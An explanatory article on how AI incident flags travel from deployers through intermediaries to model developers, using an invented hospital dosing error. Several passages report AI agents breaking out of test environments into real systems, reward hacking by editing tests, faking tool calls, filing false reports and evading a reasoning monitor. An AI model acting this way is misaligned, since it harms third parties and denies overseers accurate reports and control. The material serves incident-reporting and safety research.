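# Passing AI safety incident flags from deployers to model developers through intermediaries

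## What an incident flag is and the path it travels

An incident flag is a short, structured signal that a deployed artificial intelligence (AI) model has caused harm, nearly done so, or shown a dangerous fault. It has to travel from where the failure appeared to the company that can correct the model. Organisations that use AI seldom train the models they depend on. A bank or hospital buys a product from a firm that built it on another company's model, and that model often runs in yet another company's data centres. The people using the product are often the first to see a dangerous failure, while the company that trained the model may be two or three contracts away.

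Little has been published on the whole path. Researchers have studied how outsiders report flaws to AI companies, and lawmakers have written rules on how those companies report to governments, but the steps in between have had less attention. A similar problem arises on the internet, where a mechanism called Explicit Congestion Notification (ECN) lets overloaded equipment mark passing traffic. The receiver reports the marks back to the sender, which then slows down. The marks have to cross equipment that neither the sender nor the receiver controls, much as a safety warning has to pass through companies that neither the deployer nor the model developer controls.

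### The organisations along the path

The developer is the organisation that trained the model and can change it. A deployer uses an AI system in its own work. An intermediary is any organisation or software that handles the flag between them, such as a cloud platform, a service that routes requests to models, or a body that collects reports. One kind of intermediary, the integrator, builds a product on another company's model. The return path is the chain of organisations and systems that a flag passes through from deployer to developer.

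The EU's AI Act uses the word "provider" for both the developer and the integrator. Its 2024 wording, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 3*, defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and markets it under their own name. The developer is therefore the provider of the model, and the integrator is the provider of the system. *The Law of Stop* (2026) notes that deployers of high-risk systems must tell the provider about a serious incident before they tell the authorities. If an integrator sold the system, that notice goes to the integrator rather than the model developer.

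One company can hold several of these roles. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, adds another, the fine-tuner, which trains an existing model on new data for a narrower purpose. When a fine-tuner is involved, two organisations can change the model, and a deployer cannot easily tell whose training caused a fault.

### A wrong dose, and flag F-17

In an invented example, a hospital gives discharged patients a messaging assistant that answers questions about recovery and medicines. The software company that sells the assistant adds its own instructions to each question and sends both to a cloud platform, which runs a model that the developer trained. Two days after the company moves the assistant to an updated version of the model, the assistant tells a patient to take a painkiller every four hours, although the discharge plan specifies every eight. The patient follows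 the advice for a day, feels faint and rings the ward. A nurse reads the conversation and corrects the dose, and the hospital's safety officer raises flag F-17.

Each organisation holds a different part of the evidence.

| Organisation | Prompt and output | Model version | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | The patient's question and the answer, without the software company's added instructions | Usually only the product's name | Sees it directly |
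| Software company | Both in full, if it keeps logs | The version it requested | Knows only if the hospital tells it |
| Cloud platform | Both pass through; storage depends on settings | The version it ran | Does not see it |
| Developer | Often neither | Knows what changed between versions, but perhaps not which one answered this patient | Does not see it |

According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), signs of an AI incident are scattered across cloud providers, downstream developers and applications, and no single organisation can see them all.

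Contracts and settings determine what the cloud platform and the developer can see. Amazon Bedrock, a service for running other companies' models, copies a developer's software into accounts that Amazon staff operate. AWS, Amazon's cloud company, states in its documentation that developers therefore have no access to Bedrock's logs or to customers' prompts and completions (the model's answers). But a newer setting lets Bedrock keep customers' data and share it with the developer, and AWS requires that setting for access to certain models. AWS's *Data retention* explains that the cloud customer can choose the setting separately for each region, account or project. In the hospital's case, the cloud customer is the software company, so the hospital may never learn which setting it chose. If the software company chose zero retention and kept no log of its own, the hospital's copy of the conversation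 could be the only one left by the time F-17 is sent.

A cloud platform can also check content for its own reasons. Microsoft says its staff and systems analyse prompts and completions for harmful material and signs of misuse, though some customers may apply to modify this monitoring. Such monitoring could easily miss a polite answer about painkillers that is dangerous only when read against the discharge plan, which the hospital holds.

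The model version is the detail most likely to be missing. In *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), developers said that to fix a fault they need to know the model, its version, the channel through which the user reached it and the user's location. Most of the 12 reporting systems in that survey collect only the model's name or leave the rest to free text. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) also recommends that incident reports include the exact model and system version, and that developers and deployers log the changes in each new version. The hospital cannot supply the model version by itself, so the software company has to add it when passing F-17 on. An intermediary that only forwarded the flag would leave the developer without the version.

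### Incidents, near misses and flaws

Whether the patient's fainting spell counts as an "incident" depends on the definition. Sidhu and colleagues' survey of definitions reports that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, accepts any alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) counts only events that led to harm. The AI Act's reporting rules use a narrower term, "serious incident", which covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment. California's SB 53 uses a still narrower term, "critical safety incident", which mostly covers events involving death, bodily injury or catastrophic risk. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to escape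 controls, even if no one has been hurt, provided the deception materially raises catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act has adopted the same definition.

A case in which a patient feels faint and recovers meets the first two definitions, probably doesn't meet the European one, and falls far short of California's. If the nurse had caught the message before the patient took a tablet, the event would have been a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. It would still qualify for the AI Incident Database and under the definition in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), but not under the OECD's or the AI Act's definition.

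"Flaw" is the broadest term. Longpre and colleagues use it for conditions or behaviours that allow a breach of a policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects, whether or not harm has followed. They call conditions that may lead to an incident "hazards", the term safety engineers prefer, or "vulnerabilities", the term security specialists prefer. In the hospital's case, the flaw is the model's tendency to get dosing intervals wrong, and the incident is what happened to one patient.

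An incident flag can concern an incident, a near miss or a dangerous flaw, because the developer can act on all of them. Sidhu and colleagues point out that mature high-risk industries build near-miss surveillance into their detection systems and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. They leave open whether the same model giving the same wrong dose in ten hospitals counts as one incident or ten. It is safer for an intermediary to pass on all ten flags and let the developer group them, because discarding nine as duplicates would remove evidence of how far the fault has spread.

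A flag also differs from an incident report, which is the fuller account, with evidence, that accompanies or follows it. F-17 might be a few lines long. The report would contain the conversation, the relevant part of the discharge plan and the nurse's account, and the hospital may need days to assemble it and remove the patient's details. The hospital can send the flag on the first afternoon because a flag includes no claim about the cause.

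### How a flag differs from a government report and from information sharing

AI companies already exchange safety information with each other and report some events to governments, but these channels may not carry F-17. The clearest account of them is the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). The Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, separates three activities.

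Information sharing is an ongoing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. Its purpose is collective learning, and it needs no triggering event. Incident reporting is a formal, one-way notice to a public authority after an event that meets set criteria. The law usually requires it, and it gives the authority oversight. Incident response is the work of containing an incident and recovering from it in real time. The affected developer's own technical, legal and security teams mostly lead this work.

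F-17 fits none of these well. A specific event triggers it, as with incident reporting, but it goes to a company that can repair the model rather than to an authority that supervises the company. It may set off an incident response, but the Frontier Model Forum's account of response begins after someone has identified the incident, and F-17 is meant to help identify it. The Forum's information-sharing arrangement doesn't include the hospital either. It is a voluntary agreement from March 2025 under which six member companies exchange information on vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern, with a focus on the most serious risks of frontier AI. In slides for a May 2026 workshop, the Forum added that it takes no part in mandatory incident reporting.

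Near misses are the worst served. The Forum argues that many of them will fall below the threshold for a formal report and are better suited to voluntary sharing. That may be sensible for developers that belong to a sharing group, but hospitals don't. The Forum's members would also have to file any mandatory reports, so they have an interest in keeping thresholds high. The distinction between the three activities is still sound, and it makes the gap easier to see.

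### Why the developer needs the flag

The hospital can switch the assistant off. The software company can add an instruction about doses or return to the older version, if the platform still offers it. None of these steps helps patients elsewhere who use a different product built on the same model. Only the developer can change the model itself, and the change can reach every product at once as long as the developer or another upstream company controls access. *Deployment corrections* (2023), a proposed framework for responding to incidents after release, states this condition and excludes models whose weights (the numbers that training produces) are public. The developer of such a model can publish a corrected version but cannot recall the copies already in use.

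A well-documented case from 2025 suggests that a developer may not find such faults without help. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that degraded answers from its Claude models in August and early September. Users reported problems that the company's evaluations did not capture, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often could not examine the exchanges they needed to reproduce the bugs. One bug, which sent requests to the wrong servers, affected Anthropic's own service, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI at very different rates.

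These faults affected quality, and Anthropic did not describe them as safety incidents. But a wrong dose would be about as hard to detect, and perhaps harder, because a fluent wrong answer looks normal to anyone without the patient's file. Detection failed again in 2026, when Anthropic's internal evaluations and its staff's own use of Claude Code, its programming tool, missed three more faults in the product (InfoQ, 2026). Automated monitoring has gaps at other companies too. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of production incidents. That figure covers service failures in general, so it is only a rough guide to dangerous outputs.

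Many faults that look like the model's have other causes, and a developer that received every complaint from every product could be overwhelmed. At least one of the Claude Code faults came from a limit on the length of answers, which is a product setting and not a property of the trained model. In the hospital's case, the software company's added instructions might be to blame. But the hospital cannot determine that, and the software company can do so only in part, because it sees one product. Similar flags from several unrelated products make the model the more likely cause, and the developer is well placed to make that comparison. These concerns do weigh against sending vague flags. Anthropic could not at first distinguish the early reports from ordinary variation in feedback.

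The deployer may have no direct contact with the developer. The hospital's contract is with the software company, and it may not know whose model the assistant uses. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes a market in which users reach a model either from its developer or indirectly, through other firms' products. The number of firms in the middle has grown quickly. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, for example, went from over 1,000 organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 late that year. Longpre and colleagues found that many AI researchers did not know which reporting channels existed, and a hospital safety officer probably knows less than they do. Some bodies act as coordinators and pass reports on, but the hospital would have to know of such a body first, and Longpre and colleagues warn that the reports may not reach every affected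 developer.

### Four requirements for the return path

The flag must first reach the model developer. F-17 has to pass through the software company and perhaps the cloud platform, and each needs someone whose job is to receive it and send it on. According to the Forum's brief, a common reason information stops is that nobody is clearly responsible for a given category of it.

A flag also has to arrive in time. The routing bug in Anthropic's account began on 5 August and affected about 0.8% of requests to one model. A routine change on 29 August made it worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. The company deployed a fix on 4 September and finished extending it to Bedrock on 18 September. A clear flag in the second week of August would have been far more useful than the same flag in September. How long F-17 can safely take depends on how many other patients ask about doses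 in the meantime.

The third requirement is that the flag arrives unaltered, in the sense that the developer can tell what the hospital wrote from what others added, and can see where something is missing. The software company must still add the model version, and someone may have to remove the patient's name. If the hospital sends "wrong dosing interval, patient affected" and the developer receives "customer reports answer quality issue", the developer doesn't learn that the dosing was wrong or that a patient was affected.

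Finally, somebody who can act must notice when a flag is lost. The hospital can't tell a lost flag from one the developer is quietly working on, and if the path drops every flag, the developer sees just what it would see if the model had no faults. Silence does damage even when the message gets through. During the Claude Code trouble of 2026, users said they felt "gaslit" by the company's response to their continuing complaints (Fortune, 2026). A return path that loses one flag in ten but reveals each loss may well protect patients better than one that loses one in fifty and reveals none, because the hospital can resend F-17 if it knows the flag was lost.

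## When to raise a flag and what it must contain

A developer may hear nothing about a dangerous fault because an intermediary lost the flag or because nobody raised one. These failures need different remedies. If the hospital has a copy of F-17 but the developer never received it, the return path is at fault, and the hospital can resend the flag. If nobody wrote a flag, the only trace of the failure is in the conversation logs, assuming anyone kept them.

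### Incidents that nobody flagged

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, that three Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during security tests. The incidents had gone unflagged for months. In each test the model had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompt stated that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

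The first of the three incidents happened in April. Anthropic started reviewing its logs on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment. Anthropic had identified all three incidents by 24 July and notified the affected organisations on 27 July. Finding the incidents took two days, but the search began at least twelve weeks after the first one.

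A long return path can't explain the delay, because Anthropic was both the developer and the user of the models, which it was testing in environments built by a partner company. The victims didn't raise the alarm, and the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. PyPI, the public registry of Python software, automatically removed a malicious package about an hour after one of the models uploaded it, but an automatic removal doesn't show that an AI model wrote the package.

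Reviewing logs afterwards is an unreliable substitute for a flag. The first review covered 141,006 test runs but missed a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic later said that the review's automated search had overlooked a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. It found them in August, at least six months after the incident, while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluation organisation. Anthropic concluded that monitoring the test logs in real time would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. That seems right, but monitoring is only useful if somebody has decided which events should trigger a flag.

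### Confirmed harm, suspected harm and near misses

The main choice in setting a trigger is how much harm to wait for. If the hospital waits for confirmed harm, it raises F-17 only after a clinician establishes that the extra painkillers made the patient faint. If suspected harm is enough, the nurse can raise it as soon as she reads the conversation. A near-miss trigger would cover the wrong dose even if she had caught it before the patient took a tablet.

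Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, examined what such rules miss. They wrote eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response and applied them to ten incidents, checking whether the criteria would have triggered and on what evidence. Five incidents came out as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". They also compared the criteria with the EU AI Act and California's SB 53, and found that both laws mostly require reporting only after harm has occurred. Under SB 53, for example, the theft of a model's weights is reportable only when harm such as death or injury has followed.

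Waiting for confirmed harm is a problem because the organisation that notices a danger often can't observe what follows. A developer may notice its model helping someone to make a chemical weapon, but it can't see what that person does next outside its systems. Gomez and Machado warn in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that by the time anyone has confirmed the harm, it may be too late to intervene.

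Gomez and colleagues would escalate before harm when the time to intervene is short, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the risk and its result. They take the idea from the World Health Organization's rules, which require notification of any case of smallpox. F-17 would probably fail this test, since most patients recover from a few extra painkillers. But the test is meant for alerting governments across borders. Sending a short message to a company that can repair the model takes far less effort, so suspected harm is a reasonable trigger for it.

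There is a good case for flagging near misses too. One of the ten incidents concerned Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, where security researchers got into an exposed database in under three minutes and obtained about 1.5 million access tokens. Little harm followed and the incident scored low on actual severity, but it still triggered an alert under the near-miss criterion because it revealed a wider risk. The team found no binding AI framework that requires near-miss reports, whereas international aviation rules require investigators to examine near misses without assigning blame.

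Rules that apply to each event separately also miss harm that accumulates. At the peak, users of the image generator in xAI's Grok were producing about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. Gomez and colleagues estimate that a single image might score 2 or 3 on their five-point severity scale, while the whole series would score 4 or 5. The EU's digital resilience rules already require financial firms to add up incidents that share a root cause. A hospital can't do this for an AI model because it sees only its own patients, so it has to flag modest events for the developer to add up.

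The person on duty must also be able to apply the trigger. One of the AI Act's criteria is a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and Gomez and colleagues point out that nobody has translated this into signs that a developer could observe in its data. A hospital safety officer would find it just as hard to apply, but could check in a minute whether the assistant gave a dose that differs from the discharge plan.

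The stress test is a limited guide to flags. Its first criterion is whether AI was a causal factor, and the team discarded an alleged ricin poisoning plot in which nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. Although the criterion allows for degrees of confidence, a hospital that had to settle the cause first could not have sent F-17 on the first afternoon. All ten cases were also serious enough to have attracted attention already, so they can show which incidents a rule misses but not how many harmless events it would catch.

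### Why most automatic flags are false

Suppose the software company adds a detector that scans every session for dangerous advice. In this invented example, it scans one million sessions, ten of which contain a real incident. The detector catches 90% of those incidents and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless sessions.

- True flags: 10 × 0.9 = 9
- False flags: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
- Share of flags that are real: 9 ÷ 1,009 ≈ 0.9%

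The detector misclassifies only a small fraction of sessions, but fewer than one flag in a hundred is real because harmless sessions outnumber incidents by about 100,000 to one. Catching all ten incidents would raise the share of flags that are real to only about 1%. Reducing false alarms would help far more, but for half the flags to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless session in 111,000.

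Anthropic had a similar imbalance when it widened its search after finding the fourth incident. A first scan of about 481 million transcripts looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, or roughly 2%. Claude then had to review all 9.2 million, and it found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The flagged transcripts were not all false alarms in the strict sense, because the first scan looked for internet access rather than harm, and much of that access was presumably legitimate.

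Some filtering is legitimate because reviewing flags takes time. In the invented example, one reviewer spending ten minutes on each of the 1,009 flags would need about four working weeks. If the software company forwarded them all, and every other company building on the model did the same, the developer might not get to F-17 for months.

Filtering also loses real incidents. If a reviewer at the software company passes on 90% of the real flags and 1% of the false ones, the developer receives about eight real flags and ten false ones. Nearly half are real, so the flags are worth reading promptly. But the detector had already missed one incident in ten, and the reviewer has discarded roughly one more.

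Whether to accept that loss depends on the potential harm. Without a filter, the developer needs about 112 reviews, or 19 hours of work, to find each real incident. That much work is reasonable for finding an overdose but excessive for finding a clumsy sentence. The threshold for passing on a flag should therefore be low when someone could get hurt and higher when the worst outcome is annoyance.

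Filtering also depends on what each party can check. The hospital can compare an answer with the discharge plan, and the software company can check whether its own added instructions caused the error. The cloud platform can do neither, so it has little basis for rejecting a flag. Nobody should apply a filter designed for automatic flags to F-17, because a nurse had already checked the conversation against the patient's plan, and a much larger share of flags like hers will be real. An intermediary should keep the flags it rejects and record why it rejected them, because it can easily use filtering as a cover for withholding flags.

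### The fields of a usable flag

Reviewers can sort flags faster if every flag has the same few fields. Existing collections of AI incidents don't offer a common set of fields. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) notes that some databases hold only high-level descriptions, without the detail needed for thorough analysis.

The closest thing to a shared format is the OECD's. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) reduces 88 criteria from four existing systems to 29, seven of them mandatory. The format is for full reports that help policymakers monitor incidents, so it differs from what a developer needs in a first warning. The table compares it with seven fields for F-17, which are illustrative and not an existing standard.

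| Field | Entry in F-17 | OECD framework |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | F-17, with the hospital's name | No such criterion |
| Model version | The hospital gives the product's name; the software company adds the model version | Optional |
| Time | When the assistant gave the wrong dose | Optional; asks for the date of first known occurrence |
| Severity | Patient felt faint and recovered | Mandatory; from "hazard" to "disaster" |
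| Confidence | High that the dose was wrong, low that the model caused the error | No such criterion |
| Evidence pointer | Where the hospital stores the conversation and the discharge plan | Mandatory, as supporting material |
| Contact | The safety officer's role, telephone number and email address | Mandatory, as submitter information |

The identifier lets every organisation on the path refer to the same event, and the hospital can ask what has happened to F-17 without describing the event again. The model version and the time help the developer find the fault, so they matter more in a flag than in a report for policymakers. Perset and colleagues allow other reporting systems to make more of the criteria mandatory, so a flagging scheme could require the version and the time and remain compatible with the OECD's format.

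The flag needs two confidence ratings, one for the error and one for its cause, because the hospital knows much more about the error. The discharge plan proves that the dose was wrong but not why, and a single rating of "medium" would hide that difference. The OECD framework has no place for this distinction. One of its mandatory criteria is how the AI system relates to the incident, with options such as "direct cause", "contributing factor" and "human error", so the hospital would have to guess, or choose "other" and explain that it doesn't know yet.

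The framework's severity scale begins with "hazard", which covers events that could plausibly lead to harm, so it handles near misses better than the OECD's definition of an incident might suggest. If the nurse had caught the wrong dose in time, the hospital could still have reported the error as a hazard.

An evidence pointer gives the location of the evidence instead of including it. The hospital can then send F-17 before removing the patient's details from the conversation, and decide later who may open the file. It must make sure the file still exists when the developer asks for it.

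Pointers are also useful if an attacker caused the failure. For example, hidden text in a document might have caused the assistant to give the wrong dose, and everyone who handled a flag quoting that text would learn how to repeat the attack. *When it comes to AI incidents*, an OECD post written in a personal capacity, argues that the common framework lacks information that security teams need, such as a classification of the vulnerability. It suggests adding fields for security incidents only, or sending those incidents through a parallel process. It also reports that the standards bodies ETSI and ISO are considering building on the framework, so this gap may soon matter more.

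### Flags raised by AI agents

Flags could come from AI agents as well as people. Agents are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks, often using software tools. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose shared systems for managing them, including an incident reporting system that both agents and people could use, and an ID for each running copy of an agent. Two copies of the same model can behave differently because they have different users and histories, so a flag about an agent should include the copy's ID as well as the model version. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that these IDs are useful only if other organisations recognise them.

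An experiment from August 2026 offers some evidence on whether agents would use a reporting channel. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, gave coding agents nine programming problems with faulty automatic tests. Most of the tests rejected valid answers, and some contained wrong data. An agent in this position can report the fault or resort to reward hacking, which means passing the tests illegitimately. Gomez counted a run as reward hacking if the agent wrote expected answers directly into its code or edited the test files.

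Gomez's experiment varied whether agents had an escalation channel, a tool for sending a structured report to a human reviewer, and whether they had a written policy that prohibited reward hacking and gave examples. Gomez ran every combination with eight models from five companies: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.3 Codex; Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview; Anthropic's Claude Fable 5; xAI's Grok 4.5; and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 Code. In each combination, every model attempted each problem five times, for a total of 360 runs.

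| What the agent had | Runs with reward hacking | Runs with a report |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% | No channel |
| Channel only | 15.0% | 16.4% |
| Policy only | 9.7% | No channel |
| Channel and policy | 5.3% | 26.4% |

The policy reduced reward hacking more than the channel did, and the combination worked best. With both in place, six of the eight models stopped reward hacking, and only the two Gemini models continued. The channel alone did not help every model, as Gemini 3.5 Flash's rate rose from 24.4% to 28.9%. Adding a sentence or two to the prompt telling agents to avoid reward hacking reduced the overall rate only to 16.9%. These rates include runs in which the agent edited a faulty test but still submitted a correct solution, as in 30 of the 85 reward-hacking runs at baseline.

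The more relevant result for incident flags is that the agents' own reports identified faults that monitoring missed. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, monitored the agents' visible reasoning and code comments in the 720 runs where a channel was available and identified the fault in 275. Adding the agents' reports raised the total to 348, a gain of 10.1 percentage points. Of the 154 reports agents filed, 153 (99.4%) named the actual fault, while monitoring was right 85.8% of the time when it raised a concern.

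The 99.4% figure covers only the reports that agents chose to file. In 372 of the 720 runs, neither a report nor monitoring identified the fault. Agents also often recognised a fault without reporting it. Across all 1,800 runs, including those with the short instruction, monitoring found a concern about the tests in 44.3%, but agents mentioned one in their submitted answers in only 11.8%.

The figure also doesn't measure how often agents would raise false alarms. Gomez offered the channel only on problems with known faults, so an agent that complained about the tests had a good chance of being right. According to an appendix, some of Gemini 3.1 Pro's reports concerned problems with no catalogued fault. This is hard to reconcile with the main results, where all nine problems have a catalogued fault and all 43 of that model's reports count as accurate. In deployment, almost every session would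 be sound. If agents sent unfounded reports in only one sound session in a thousand, a million sessions would again produce about 1,000 false flags.

The channel's own effect is uncertain because agents given the channel were also told that reporting was always preferable to gaming the tests. That encouragement may have mattered as much as the tool. Gomez acknowledges this, and also that nine problems from one programming benchmark are a narrow base. Each agent that reported received an automatic receipt saying its report was in a queue for human review, but the experiment did not test whether a reviewer would act on it, and no other company stood between the agent and the reviewer.

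Anthropic's incidents are mixed evidence on whether such a channel would help outside a test. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. A way to stop and report might have prevented that. Claude Mythos 5, however, repeatedly reasoned that the real internet was a simulation, and a model that has reached that conclusion has no reason to report an incident. A new monitor that reads models' reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident when Anthropic tested it, because it accepted that reasoning. People who can see the effects in the real world therefore still need their own way to raise a flag.

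A dishonest agent could also misuse the channel. Gomez cites work by Ye and Steinhardt (2026) in which misaligned agents filed false reports to eliminate competitors. METR investigated the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and estimated that more than 7% of the transcripts it reviewed contained tool calls that agents had deliberately faked. An agent's report is also a tool call, so a developer can't assume its contents are true. The software that runs the agent can add the model version, the time and the agent's ID, so that the agent supplies only its account of the fault.

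## Finding the right developer: direct, relayed and coordinated routes

A flag with every field filled in can still go to the wrong company. The hospital knows the name of its messaging assistant, but to address F-17 to the developer, it must also know whose model the assistant uses and whether another firm has modified that model since its release. Victims outside the chain of contracts have even less information, because they may never have bought anything from the company whose model harmed them.

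### How Hugging Face's attacker came to light

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, did not know which model had powered the AI agents that broke into its production systems. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an attack run from start to finish by an autonomous agent system. After analysing more than 17,000 recorded events, its staff still could not tell whether the attacker had bypassed the safeguards of a commercial model or was running an open-weight one, meaning a model whose weights anyone can download.

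The agents belonged to OpenAI, which didn't know this either. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives the following sequence.

- **16 July:** Hugging Face discloses the attack.
- **17 July:** OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the attack affected OpenAI's data.
- **19 July:** A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert about unusual activity in its research systems. Staff link the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but see no connection with Hugging Face.
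- **20 July:** OpenAI's responders find Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at another company. They contact Hugging Face, which has already replaced two of those credentials. Hugging Face reports that the same account and an OpenAI hostname appear in its own investigation.
- **21 July:** OpenAI discloses its role publicly.

Hugging Face's post independently confirms only the first date. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) repeats the others but relies on OpenAI's report.

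OpenAI and Hugging Face were in contact three days before they made the connection, so Hugging Face already had a way to reach the developer. OpenAI wrote on 17 July as a possible victim, and neither side had reason then to compare evidence about the attacker. The match came from comparing credentials, an account and a hostname. OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face first noticed the hostname or whether Hugging Face staff recognised whose it was. A victim that can't name the model can still include such identifiers in its flag, and any developer that receives them can search its own records for them.

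The agents' methods made the attack harder to trace. They used credentials that Hugging Face's users had accidentally made public, and they sent some of their traffic through a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform. An investigator working backwards from the attack would have reached those uninvolved parties first. Identifying the model version would have been even harder. One of the two models was GPT-5.6 Sol, but most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had not intended to release, and no outsider could have named it in a flag.

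### Three routes for F-17

The hospital is better placed because it at least knows which company sold it the assistant. It could send F-17 directly to the developer, ask the software company to relay it, or give it to a coordinator, a body that receives flags and routes them to every organisation affected.

| Route | Who can lose the flag | Who learns confidential data | Who can link similar cases |
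|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The hospital, by choosing the wrong developer; the developer's own staff | The developer | The developer, across all products built on its model |
| Relayed | The software company, the cloud platform or the developer | Every company that can read the flag | Each company among its own customers; the developer only among flags that arrive |
| Coordinated | The coordinator or any recipient | The coordinator and the recipients it selects | The coordinator, across several developers |

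The direct route exposes the patient's details to the fewest organisations. But the developer would still need the model version, and perhaps logs, from the software company, so a hospital that writes to the developer should send the software company a copy.

Even a flag that reaches the right company may not lead to action. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to the same cybersecurity evaluation and found that agents were using a software store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. In early July, after agents had taken control of the store, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know how significant the agents' messages were. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.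 These were internal alerts about the company's own systems, and a hospital's message to a general support address would probably be even less likely to get a timely response.

Relaying makes flags much easier to address because nobody needs to know the whole path. The hospital knows its software company, the software company knows its cloud platform, and the platform knows whose model it runs. Each can add what it knows. However, the flag can be lost at any handover. If, hypothetically, each of three handovers succeeds 90% of the time, only 73% of flags reach the developer (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

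Relaying a flag also exposes confidential information to more parties. The cloud platform does not need to read a patient's conversation to forward a warning about it. F-17 largely avoids this problem because it contains only a pointer to the evidence. The software company may also want to keep its added instructions secret, but the developer needs to see them too.

### What a coordinator adds

A coordinator is most useful when the sender doesn't know whom to tell, or when the same fault affects several developers. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel, summarises a 2025 proposal by 34 authors for a Disclosure Coordination Center. The Center would take a standard report and send it to everyone who might have to act, including data providers, system developers, app developers, government agencies, and the hubs and hosting services that distribute models.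 The public would learn of the flaw after a delay. For sensitive flaws, the Center would set the length of that delay and handle requests to extend it.

The delay matters because a prompt that defeats one model often defeats others, so publishing such a flaw early would expose every product still unrepaired. Longpre and Appel also recommend that reports about a model's outputs include statistics on how often the bad output appears. A hospital with one conversation can't provide these, so for a flag like F-17 the developer would have to run tests to measure the frequency.

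FLARE-AI is the closest thing to a working version. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, announced it on 1 July as an open-source demonstration, developed with 49 experts from 32 organisations. The survey behind it covered 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, cybersecurity groups and organisations that collect flaws. It identified five recurring problems:

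- Reporters have trouble finding the channels.
- The systems differ in scope and use incompatible categories.
- They collect information inconsistently and miss details that recipients need.
- They don't work together.
- They give no guidance on material that is illegal even to possess, such as child sexual abuse images.

According to Longpre and colleagues, groups that receive reports rarely share them with others affected. A researcher who finds a flaw affecting a dozen companies could spend a day or more filling in a form for each.

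With FLARE-AI, the reporter completes one form with six required fields and an optional path of up to 30. The software turns the answers into a machine-readable report and pre-selects developers, coordinators and databases that seem relevant, and the reporter decides which of them should receive it. At launch, FLARE-AI could deliver reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to take them. For the rest, it produced a list of recipients and a file to download. Zhu and colleagues consulted Anthropic, Google, MITRE and CERT, among others, but they do not say which organisations could receive reports directly. If the hospital had used the demonstration for F-17, the flag might have stayed on the safety officer's computer.

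Getting more recipients to sign up would not fully solve the addressing problem, because if the hospital enters only the assistant's name, the coordinator still has to know which model the assistant runs. Longpre and Appel acknowledge that companies often build models into products without the public knowing, which makes it hard to list everyone who needs a report. Longpre and colleagues leave to future work the flaws that spread through fine-tuning, shared training data or dependence on another company's model. F-17 may well be of the last kind. Without a register of which products use which models, a coordinator would have to ask the software company, and the flag would again depend on that intermediary.

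The benefit of having a coordinator link cases is more certain. Suppose hospitals using three different assistants, built on models from two developers, all report wrong dosing intervals. Neither developer could tell that the fault is common to both models, but a coordinator that receives every flag could. A common fault might point to shared training data or to a weakness in how language models handle discharge plans.

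However, a coordinator concentrates the risk of loss. With the invented figures above, a relayed flag fails to arrive 27% of the time. If ten hospitals report the same fault through ten unrelated chains, the chance that the developer hears from none of them is about two in a million. If all ten use a coordinator that is out of action 5% of the time, the chance that none gets through promptly is at least 5%, however many hospitals report. This comparison makes relaying look too reliable, because the ten hospitals may well have bought the same assistant from the same software company, which would then also be a single point of failure. But a coordinator's mistakes affect more products than any one vendor's, since a bad rule for sorting flags could discard every report of a certain kind. Its files would also describe many unrepaired flaws, which would make them a target for attackers.

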